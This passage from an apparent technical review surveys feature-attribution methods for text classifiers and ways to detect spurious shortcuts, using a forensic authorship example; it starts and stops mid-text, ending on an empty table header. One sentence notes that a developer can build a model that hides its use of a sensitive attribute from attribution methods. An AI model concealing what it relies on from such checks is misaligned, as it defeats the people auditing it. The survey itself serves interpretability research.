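The averages add up to 0.6, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.7. "Invoice" accounts for three quarters of that rise. Any unpaid subcontractor might use the word, so most of the score probably reflects the shared subject. The word could still partly reflect the writer's style if everyone else on the forum writes "bill".

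The cost doubles with every extra word. Twenty words have 1,048,576 possible subsets, and the classifier would have to score each one. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a version of Shapley values for machine learning, along with ways of approximating it. To represent missing words, SHAP averages the model's output over the values those words might have had. One approximation, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but replaces LIME's distance weights with

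π(*z*) = (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*)],

where *k* is the number of words kept and C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them. Versions that keep nearly all the words or hardly any count for most. If the software scored every subset, these weights would reproduce the Shapley values exactly.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the user has decided how to represent missing words, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes that feature matter more. But a different set of reasonable axioms leads to integrated gradients, and the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign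 the whole output to *x*₁, while Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

One number per word also leaves out how words work together. In the forum example, the two words together add 0.1 less than the sum of their separate effects, and no list of single-word scores shows this. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) searches for such interactions in long texts. It masks random sets of words, trains a simpler model to predict the resulting scores and reads the important combinations from that model. It predicted the original model's output about 15 to 25 per cent better than single-word scores did. The paper also cites an earlier result on long inputs, in which SHAP scores predicted the effect of masking words worse than always guessing the average would have.

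### What counts as a word, and as its absence

The formulas treat a text as a list of separate items that can be present or absent, but written language does not divide neatly into such items. A classifier may split "whilst" into the tokens "whil" and "st", which might score 0.10 and 0.05. The word then scores 0.15 if the software adds these or 0.075 if it averages them, and a heat map rarely shows which it did. With averaging, the word scores also no longer add up to the output.

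The software also needs a way to delete a word. It can close the gap, insert a mask token, insert the padding used to fill out short texts, or replace the numbers that represent the word with zeros. All of these can produce input unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may drop just because the altered input is strange. For example, deleting "whilst" removes the link between two clauses, so a lower score could come from the broken grammar. Replacing "whilst" with "while" keeps the sentence natural.

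Word scores cannot express a property that belongs to no single word, such as sentence length or word order. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a similar case in images, where a model calls sepia photographs "retro". Pointing to patches of the image cannot explain that label, because every patch is equally brown. If a text classifier matches two texts because both writers put the subordinate clause first, an attribution method will still divide the credit among the words. It may give some to "whilst", some to a comma and a little to everything else. The analyst would see what looks like a list of favourite words, with no hint that the match depended on syntax.

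### Scores that depend on two texts

An authorship score belongs to a pair of texts. The forum example avoided this by changing only the threat, but "invoice" raises the score only because of something in the suspect's posts, and a heat map of the threat does not show what. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended integrated gradients to models that turn two texts into embeddings and compare them. Their result is a table with a row for each token in one text and a column for each token in the other:

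*F*(*a*, *b*) = Σ *Aᵢⱼ*

Each entry *Aᵢⱼ* is the joint contribution of token *i* in text *a* and token *j* in text *b*. In one example, the method linked "not … good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other, and "coffee" to "coffee".

The equation is exact only for an altered model. Möller and colleagues shifted the embeddings so that a sequence of padding tokens had an embedding of zero, replaced cosine similarity with a dot product and retrained the model. These changes lowered their best model's performance by 1.7 points. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) reports that an approximate version works with unaltered models and that its results correlate sufficiently with the exact ones.

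These tables are hard to read because they are so large. Comparing a 200-token threat with a 200-token post produces 40,000 entries, and comparing it with forty such posts produces 1.6 million. Showing only the largest entries would be unreliable. In Möller and colleagues' tests, the top 5 per cent of entries added up to 77 per cent of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. They had to include at least 78 per cent of all entries to bring the standard deviation below 5 points. A few large positive entries can mislead partly because other entries are negative, where a mismatch lowers the score.

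The models in these tests judged similarity of meaning and relied most on nouns and verbs. If an authorship classifier showed the same pattern, an examiner would have reason to suspect that it was matching texts by topic.

### The dispute over attention weights

Many networks already contain numbers that look like word scores. In a step called attention, the network combines information from different words, giving each a weight so that the weights add up to 1. Software can colour words by these weights with almost no extra computation.

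Jain and Wallace (*Attention is not Explanation*, 2019) tested whether attention weights identify the words that matter. They used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads words in sequence, and compared how attention and gradients ranked the words. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical order, agreement averaged about 0.37 for film reviews and 0.08 to 0.13 for posts about baseball and hockey. Attention agreed even less with deletion scores. They also searched for different weights that left the output unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitute weights emphasised "was", but the model gave the same answer.

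Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace reported but rejected their argument from substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted those weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a working model computes its weights from parameters trained together with the rest of the network. The model's own weights can be an accurate account of what it did even if another set would produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that on some of the datasets a model with equal weights on every word did almost as well, so those datasets could not show whether attention weights explain a model's output.

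They then gave trained attention weights to a simpler model that considers each word separately. On film reviews, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.905 with these weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with substitute weights from a model trained to produce them. The trained weights therefore carry some information about which words are useful, but this result does not show that the output depended on the highlighted words. Sundararajan and colleagues had already pointed out that a word can influence an LSTM by routes that the weights leave out.

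*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the matter contested, and notes that most of the evidence came from classifiers rather than models that generate text. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) offer a practical compromise in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Language models calculate many sets of attention weights, and some are far more informative than others. Their method deletes random parts of many training texts and learns which sets of weights best predict the effects, so it can score a new text without further deletions. Its scores were about as accurate as those from repeated deletion, while a plain average of all the weights was often quite inaccurate.

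### Language models that write their answers

An analyst can also ask a general language model whether two texts share an author. The model writes its answer one token at a time, using the tokens it has already written as part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that the same attribution method then gives different scores depending on exactly what the user asks it to measure. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", its own first three words help to predict "noir". If the user holds those words fixed and scores only the English sentence, the method credits "black".

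Over 120 general-knowledge questions, the model's own earlier words received 29 per cent of the attribution and the question received 25 per cent. Someone could wrongly conclude that the question hardly mattered. In the forum case, a model might write that both texts complain about invoices and then answer "same author". A heat map of that answer could highlight the model's own sentence and leave the threat pale, even if the word "invoice" in the threat had prompted that sentence. To examine the evidence, the analyst should score only the words of the two texts.

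Computation becomes a greater concern as models grow. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, describes the repeated steps of integrated gradients as requiring too much computation to be practical for a model with a trillion parameters. Completeness can also fail. When Nguyen tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, the model switched sub-networks along the path from the baseline, and the scores missed the correct total by a large margin. Holding the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced the error substantially.

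*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) returns to plain gradients, which need one backward run. Two of its three measures show which input tokens most affect the model's whole range of predictions or its confidence, rather than a single output word. In tests of the effect of removing the top-scored tokens, these two outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 comparisons across six language models. The scores are lengths, so they have no sign and do not add up to the output. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik and Bastian, 2026) combines the effect of masking each token with information about how the gradients themselves change, and reports more faithful scores than existing methods on several models.

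### Pooling scores to find suspicious words

To find out whether a classifier habitually relies on subject words, an analyst can pool the scores from many texts. Li and colleagues averaged each word's deletion score over all the test texts that contained it. An agency could do the same with thousands of pairs of forum posts, sort the words by their average and look for "invoice" near the top. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, also filtered out spurious keywords, a precaution that requires retraining the classifier. They trained it repeatedly on different random parts of the data and pooled the integrated gradients into keywords for each class before filtering them.

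An average can hide a pattern that affects only some texts. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, therefore grouped texts whose highest-scoring words were similar. They scored the words in 2,500 film reviews that a BERT classifier had judged negative, using the lengths of the gradients. In one group, the top terms were almost all digits, because the reviews contained ratings such as "4/10", which reveal the label without the rest of the text. The group contained about half of the 245 reviews with such a rating and very few others. Integrated gradients did poorly at the same task.

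A list of influential words still mixes good evidence with bad. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) proposes comparing the influential words from two collections of texts. "Good" and "terrible" should influence a classifier in reviews of any kind, so a word that is influential in only one collection is more likely to be a shortcut. This comparison would probably flag "invoice" if the second collection were about cookery. But it could also flag "whilst" if the second collection were American, and in authorship work, a word that is influential in only one community's writing may be the evidence an examiner wants.

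## Do feature attributions reveal spurious signals?

When a heat map highlights "invoice", the analyst usually cannot tell whether the map is right, because there is no independent record of what the classifier used. Researchers address this problem by planting a shortcut in the training data, confirming that the trained model relies on it, and then checking whether an attribution method gives the planted words the highest scores.

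### Planted words in reviews and comments

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran this experiment on text classifiers. They used short film reviews of about 20 tokens, film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They invented marker words that occurred nowhere in these texts and built three kinds of shortcut from them:

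- **Single word.** One marker word always means label 0 and another always means label 1.
- **Word in context.** The same marker words determine the label only if a further special word is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both marker words are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The last two imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" alone is uninformative. For each shortcut, the researchers copied some of the texts, inserted the marker words into the copies at random positions and set the labels by the rule. The copies made each dataset 20 per cent larger. For the two-word shortcuts, they also put single marker words into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the presence of a marker word did not identify a text as artificial.

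They then trained BERT and an LSTM on each mixture. On new texts containing the shortcut, every one of these models was right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, while models that had never seen the shortcut scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing. On the ordinary test texts, the planted shortcuts lowered accuracy by 0.6 points or less on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed them.

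The table gives each method's precision on the short film reviews. Precision here is the share of planted words that the method ranked at the top, meaning first for a single word and in the first two places for a pair.

| Method | BERT: single word | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single word | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
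| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Gradient length worked best for BERT and worst for the LSTM, where it typically found only one word of each pair. Gradient times input did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. LIME was the most consistent of the four methods, but its precision for BERT's ordered pairs fell to 0.71 on the long reviews.

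Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. When BERT's gradients were reduced to scores by averaging their components instead of taking their length, precision fell below 0.5 on every dataset. With BERT and the single-word shortcut, replacing the zero baseline with mask tokens raised the precision of integrated gradients from 0.29 to 0.71 on the short reviews and from 0.59 to 0.99 on the long ones. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference.

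Bastings and colleagues therefore suggest that developers plant the kind of shortcut they worry about in their own data and see which method finds it. An agency could insert an invented company name into same-author training pairs, though it would then have to retrain its classifier. A method that found the invented name might still miss an ordinary word such as "invoice", because the planted words in their experiments determined the label completely, whereas a shared subject only makes one label more likely and does so through many ordinary words.

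The experiment also covers only shortcuts that consist of words. The researchers left out word overlap and syntax partly because they doubted a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

### Agreement between methods

Without a planted shortcut, a user may see several conflicting heat maps and have no way to choose between them. In one film review, Bastings and colleagues found that the length of the gradient gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, both gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names in the reviews could not tell from these scores whether it did.

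In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attributions are safer to trust when several methods agree. They used GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model, and scored internal features rather than words. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, had re-expressed the model's internal numbers as 32,768 features meant to be easier to interpret. The researchers trained a small classifier to judge film reviews from these features and applied SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to it. They also changed the features one by one and measured how far GPT-2's preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful" moved.

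The three methods ranked the features similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlation with the size of the measured effects was 0.28 at best, and none reliably predicted the direction of those effects. This gap may be partly due to the study design, because the scores were for the small classifier while the measurements were of GPT-2 itself. But the methods also shared some components, including the same 100 background examples as a baseline, so they could easily have made the same mistakes.

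### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Unlike Bastings and colleagues, an analyst may not know which words to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations expose a shortcut that the user has no reason to suspect. It uses image classifiers that estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays or identify dog breeds.

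Researchers planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To check that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If the model then moved more than 85 per cent of these images to the class with the planted signal, they classed it as spurious. A normal model had to move fewer than 10 per cent for every signal.

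The researchers compared heat maps from four gradient-based methods using a measure of visual similarity. Random images score close to 0 on this measure, and anything above 0.75 is high. On hand X-rays with the tag, the spurious model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For the blurred background, the scores were 0.13 to 0.21, so the maps largely missed this signal even when it was in the image and the researchers knew where to look.

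The maps also produced false alarms. When a normal model processed X-rays with the tag, its maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal map, although the model did not use the tag. A user could easily have rejected a sound model because of these maps.

The researchers compared the two models' maps on images without the signal, to imitate a user who does not know about it. They concluded that the methods could not conclusively reveal a model's reliance on the signal. The similarity scores support this less firmly than its wording suggests, because for three of the four methods the two models' maps of hand X-rays were only weakly alike, at 0.35 to 0.39. But a user normally has no sound model to compare with, and even an odd-looking map of a hand would not suggest that the model relies on a hospital tag.

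Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw heat maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Others saw how strongly the model depended on named concepts, or which training images had influenced it most. The table shows the median rating of the spurious model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

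| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Heat maps made people slightly more cautious, but not enough to reject the model, even after a warning. The only group that rejected it had received both a warning and concept scores. Someone has to name a concept before it can be scored, so concept scores can confirm a problem with a hospital tag only if someone already suspects it.

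*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different measure that can compare all types of explanation when the spurious signal is unknown, and argues that some types may detect such signals.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes earlier experiments, from 2018, that tested whether a heat map depends at all on what the model has learned. Some methods produced similar maps even after researchers replaced the model's parameters with random numbers or shuffled the training labels. Methods that pass only positive gradients back through the network, such as guided backpropagation, are especially prone to this. In Adebayo and colleagues' later experiments, guided backpropagation highlighted the hospital tag better than any other method, but it also came closest to the ideal map when the model ignored the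 tag. It may simply outline whatever is conspicuous in an image.

### Cues that are missing from the text

An attribution method can score only what is in the input. If an analyst examines twenty pairs of forum posts and none of them mentions money, no heat map will highlight "invoice", however much the classifier relies on that word elsewhere. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to examine inputs that contain the suspected signal, and to compute the scores for the output that the signal would make more likely. For the forum classifier, the analyst would explain the same-author score for pairs in which both posts are about unpaid bills. An analyst who had not thought of unpaid bills would find such pairs only by luck.

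A classifier can also respond to something a text lacks. If most threats on the forum omit a greeting, the missing greeting may raise the score, but there is no word to highlight. Xie and Al-Moubayed found a similar weakness in attribution scores for internal features. They added an opinion to neutral sentences, or deleted the only opinionated word from others, and checked whether the scores identified the features that had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but 0.52 for deletions, even though 77 per cent of the deletions moved GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" in the expected direction.

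### The same score for different behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of methods cannot guarantee an answer to a question analysts often ask, whether the output would change if a feature changed. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

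For example, suppose a model has a single input, *x* = 1, and the baseline is 0. Completeness then allows only one score, *f*(1) − *f*(0).

| Model | *f*(0) | *f*(1) | Score of *x* | Effect of raising *x* slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = *x* | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| *f* = 3*x* − 2*x*² | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |
| *f* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no change |
| *f* = *x*² − *x* | 0 | 0 | 0 | output rises |

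The first two models get the same score but react to the same change in opposite ways. The last two both get a score of zero, which a user would naturally read as "this input does not matter", but that is false for one of them. The score depends only on the two end points, while the user wants to know what happens near *x* = 1. In a model with many inputs, linearity allows the same construction for any one input.

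The theorem assumes that the possible models include ones with simple bends of this kind, as neural networks do, and that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user has in mind. Take any rule that uses the scores to decide whether a model depends on a feature. Its sensitivity is its chance of detecting the dependence in the hardest model that has it, and its specificity is its chance of clearing the hardest model that does not. The theorem states that

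specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both, so no rule based on such scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing on every model.

This result describes the worst case, and a particular trained model may be much easier to interpret. For example, integrated gradients found every planted single word in the short reviews classified by Bastings and colleagues' LSTM. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing on the images.

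How far the theorem applies to text depends on which changes the analyst cares about. The proof needs inputs that can take more than a few values, such as the numbers that represent a word inside the network, so it doesn't cover a word that is only marked present or absent. If "invoice" were the only word that mattered and the analyst only wanted to know the effect of deleting it, its score would equal that effect exactly. The theorem applies again if the analyst wants to know the effect of replacing "invoice" with "bill" or "payment", because the network represents those words with different numbers.

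Users can still answer some questions about a model. Gradients correctly describe the effect of a sufficiently small change, and most attribution methods are accurate for a model that is a weighted sum. Users can also skip attribution and run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs a ten-pixel watermark would require, assuming the model's output never changes faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of the models whose output moves by over 1 per cent when the pixels change by 5 per cent, and would never raise a false alarm.

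### Damage from deleted words

LIME, SHAP and simple deletion rely on texts with missing words, which are often bad English. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) asked people to rate altered texts from three classification tasks. The raters judged 43.5 per cent of the texts fluent when software had deleted a word, compared with 95.5 per cent when a language model had reworded the passage.

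When deleting a word changes a classifier's label, the result is hard to interpret because the deletion may also have changed the text's meaning. In one test on film reviews, deleting the highest-scoring word changed the label in 17.6 per cent of cases. Only 1.7 per cent of cases both changed label and passed automatic checks for unchanged meaning and natural wording. In some of the label changes that failed these checks, the deletion had removed the reviewer's opinion, so the new label may have been correct.

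Missing input can also push a classifier consistently towards one label. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a classifier that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when other parts of the scan are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible. If missing words pushed the forum classifier towards "different authors", deleting almost any word would lower the score, and harmless words would look like evidence. A developer can exploit such weaknesses to build a model that hides its use of a sensitive attribute from attribution methods.

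Their remedy, MCal, leaves the model alone and corrects its outputs. If *z* is the list of scores that the model gives to the possible labels, MCal replaces it with

*Wz* + *b*,

where software chooses the numbers in *W* and *b* so that the label for an altered input matches the label for the complete one as often as possible. The best version uses a separate correction for each proportion of missing input. Across medical images, tables and exam questions, MCal reduced the drift and often did better than retraining the whole model. It also improved LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans, though Sridhar and colleagues did not report the same comparison for text.

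MCal would help less with the forum classifier, which outputs only a similarity score. All versions of the threat with one word missing would get the same correction, so the words' order of importance would normally stay the same. MCal could matter more for LIME and SHAP, which compare versions with different numbers of missing words. In either case, the explanation would describe the corrected model, not the one that produced the original 0.83.

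### Attributions as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of attribution can accept most of these results. They argue that a heat map is useful even if it proves nothing by itself, because it can suggest a hypothesis that someone then confirms by editing texts, as Ravuru and Srivastava do. For example, LIME's high scores for "Posting" in newsgroup messages pointed to a cue that nobody had planted.

Pooling many explanations is more likely to reveal spurious signals than inspecting them one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that most studies still examine images individually, without a statistical test across the dataset. It also cites work in which researchers grouped similar heat maps and found recurring shortcuts in image classifiers without knowing in advance what to look for. This partly answers Adebayo and colleagues, whose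 participants had to judge the explanations without such a search.

Another approach traces a decision back to parts of the training examples. Bacha and George used it to find shortcuts based on small image patches, which ordinary heat maps had missed. An analyst could use it to learn that a match depends on training pairs about debt, even if the words highlighted in the heat map don't look suspicious. Earlier work on text had mixed success. One attempt identified planted single-word shortcuts in short film reviews only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this to its use of averaged gradients.

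Chen and Besenk measured how much attribution adds to a search for errors in small language models that sort film reviews, news stories and software bug reports. Their software chose a word and had another language model weaken or remove it. It counted a failure if the label changed and the edited text passed automatic checks for preserved meaning and fluency. The failures showed that the classifiers relied too heavily on names and formatting.

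The full procedure found 2.3 times as many such failures as simpler ways of altering texts, but most of the gain came from the rewording. Rewording instead of deleting raised the average failure rate from 1.48 to 4.27 per cent. Choosing the word by its attribution score instead of at random raised it only from 3.91 to 4.63 per cent. Even that comparison was biased towards attribution, because the scores came from a version of the deletion method, which selects words by how much the output changes when they are removed. When the software inserted misleading words instead, attribution made no reliable difference.

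In the forum case, the police can suspect without a heat map that the invoices raised the score. A heat map would be more useful if it showed them something they had not considered, such as a line of text that the forum automatically adds to posts sent from a phone.

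## How can controlled tests show what a classifier relies on?

The police can test their suspicion about the invoices by replacing the unpaid invoices in the threat with another grievance, such as a damaged van, leaving the other words alone and running the classifier again. If the score falls from 0.83 to 0.60, the classifier was using the invoices for this pair of texts. If it stays near 0.83, the score depends mostly on something else.

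A controlled edit changes one property of a text but leaves the correct answer unchanged. It shows whether a particular classifier uses a correlation, such as the one between authorship and subject. Counting how often same-author pairs share a subject cannot show this.

A classifier that returned 0.83 for every pair would pass all such tests. Testers therefore also need to make small changes that do alter the correct answer, and check whether the output changes to match. A collection of texts changed in this way is called a contrast set. HANS, McCoy and colleagues' test of word overlap, applies a similar idea. For the forum classifier, testers could use an angry post about the same invoices by a different subcontractor, which should score much lower.

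### From a suspected pattern to a measured effect

Testers first have to decide what to edit. Attribution scores can suggest candidates, but Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model to find them. In their procedure, UNMASK, they gave GPT-4o 5,000 MultiNLI training examples in small batches, with the labels hidden, and prompted it to list surface patterns that recur but are irrelevant to the task. GPT-4o had to write each pattern as a rule that a computer can run. One rule returns "true" if the hypothesis contains "no", "never", "not" or another word from a fixed list. Everyone who applies the rule to the same new text will get the same result.

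GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the software removed duplicates and faulty rules. UNMASK then tested whether each pattern was associated with each of the three labels. That makes 516 tests, and about 26 would pass at the usual 5 per cent significance level by chance alone. The procedure therefore corrects for the number of tests and repeats them on examples it has set aside.

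UNMASK measures the association between a pattern and a label with an odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In the examples set aside, 53 per cent of pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis were contradictions, compared with about 28 per cent of the other pairs, giving an odds ratio of 2.86. UNMASK kept ten patterns, chosen for how strongly they were associated with the label, how common they were and how well they predicted the label.

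Before any editing, UNMASK tests models on examples where a pattern points to the wrong label, such as hypotheses that contain "never" but do not contradict the premise. A model that uses the pattern should answer "contradiction" too often on these examples. BERT and RoBERTa both failed this check on all ten patterns. This result is only a correlation, because sentences with "never" may be harder for some other reason.

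In the decisive step, GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same. The software runs the rule again to confirm that the pattern has gone. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new text without seeing the original label, and the software rejects the edit if the two labels differ. For each accepted edit, UNMASK then calculates

Δ*p* = *p*(*y* | edited text) − *p*(*y* | original text),

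where *y* is the label that the pattern predicts and *p* is the probability the classifier gives it. Each text is compared with its own edited version, so differences between texts cancel out. UNMASK counts a pattern as exploited if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant at the 1 per cent level.

The table shows five of the ten patterns.

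| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Average change for BERT (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | yes | no |
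| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | not shown | not shown |

The odds ratios are a poor guide to how much the models rely on each pattern. The strongest association in the data is the only one of the ten that UNMASK could not confirm for either model, and the pattern with the largest effect has an unremarkable odds ratio. BERT also used three patterns that RoBERTa did not.

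However, the unconfirmed pattern is rare, and the test had only 27 distinct examples. A test of that size would detect an effect of the measured size only about a third of the time, so BERT may well use the pattern.

### A result of zero, and two attempts at repair

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on film reviews, where they expected it to find nothing. Words such as "terrible" and "superb" predict the label because they express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. UNMASK found ten patterns strongly associated with the label in each of two collections, and had enough examples to test 13 of the 20. BERT exploited none of those 13. The average change was about a quarter of a point in one collection and two thirds of a point in the other. The edits had to preserve the reviewer's opinion, so when GPT-4o removed "terrible", it had to express the dislike another way, and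 BERT still recognised it. The experiment used one training run of one model.

If a model depends on a shortcut, weakening that dependence should improve its accuracy on texts where the shortcut fails. The researchers retrained BERT with less weight on examples that the confirmed patterns could explain. Its accuracy on HANS, where guessing scores 50 per cent, rose from 52.4 to 65.0 per cent, while its accuracy on the ordinary test fell only slightly. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74.5 to 78.6 per cent.

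Retraining only partly fixed the problem. On items where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it, BERT's accuracy rose from 10 to 55 per cent, though results varied widely between training runs. On the items that test the two narrower versions of the shortcut, it reached only 19 and 35 per cent. UNMASK had correctly identified word overlap as a problem, but a developer would have been wrong to assume that retraining had removed it.

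The other repair concerned CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. All ten patterns that UNMASK selected affected both models, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points. Six of the patterns were words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations. A classifier that relies on such words tends to flag harmless comments that mention these groups.

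The researchers therefore measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight groups, and reported the worst of the 16 results. Retraining only the last layer, on examples balanced using the rules, raised this figure from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent for BERT and from 55.7 to 72.1 per cent for RoBERTa. Earlier work that relied on people to label the groups had reached 70.1 per cent.

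### Keeping the subject the same

Authorship classifiers are harder to test by editing texts. Swapping "invoice" for "van" changes a word or two, but changing a post's subject from debt to football means rewriting its sentences, and then the text is no longer entirely the suspect's. Researchers therefore often leave the texts unedited and choose pairs by the same author on different subjects, or by different authors on the same subject.

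Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, did this with posts from 100 Reddit communities. They took different-author pairs from the same conversation, from the same community or at random, and trained and tested RoBERTa models on each kind. The same-author pairs were identical in all three cases. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a same-author pair scores higher than a different-author pair. Guessing gives 0.5.

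| Different-author pairs in training | Tested on same conversation | Tested on same community | Tested on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Same community | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The model trained on random pairs scores highest on the random test, at 0.79, but does little better than guessing when the two writers are in the same conversation. An agency that saw only the right-hand column would buy this model, even though it is the worst at telling apart two people arguing about the same subject, such as unpaid bills.

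The design controls for topic only in the different-author pairs, because 27 per cent of the same-author pairs also came from a single conversation. *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts* (2025) controls for topic in both kinds of pair. It pairs one speaker's calls on different topics and compares them with pairs of calls by different speakers on the same topic. In its hardest version, the different speakers are on the same call, so they share subtopics too.

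Wegmann and colleagues also tested whether models match sentences by style or by content when the two conflict. Given a sentence, a model had to choose between one in the same style about something else and one with the same meaning in a different style. RoBERTa chose the match in style 5 per cent of the time before any training on authorship, and 42 per cent after the best training with controlled pairs. Even then it chose the match in meaning more often, but the task is hard because the wrong answer usually repeats many of the original sentence's words.

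Controlling for topic can leave other shortcuts in place. When the researchers grouped posts by their embeddings in the best model, one group consisted largely of posts that used a different kind of apostrophe from the rest. Apostrophes may reflect a person's habits, but they can also depend on the phone or keyboard, so a match based on them might show only that two people use similar devices.

### Swapping the subjects

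*The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021) introduces a test that shows how many of an authorship classifier's errors are caused by an article's subject. The test uses articles by 12 *Guardian* writers, divided into two groups of six. In training, one group's articles might all be about politics and the other's all about society. In the test, the groups swap subjects. A system that has learned subjects instead of styles will then attribute a politics article to someone in the wrong group, the one that wrote about politics in training.

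Each article could be attributed to eleven wrong writers, six of them in the other group, so errors unrelated to subject should fall in that group by chance about 55 per cent of the time. The last column compares each system with that figure.

| System | Correct | Wrong writer, same group | Wrong writer, other group | Share of errors in other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
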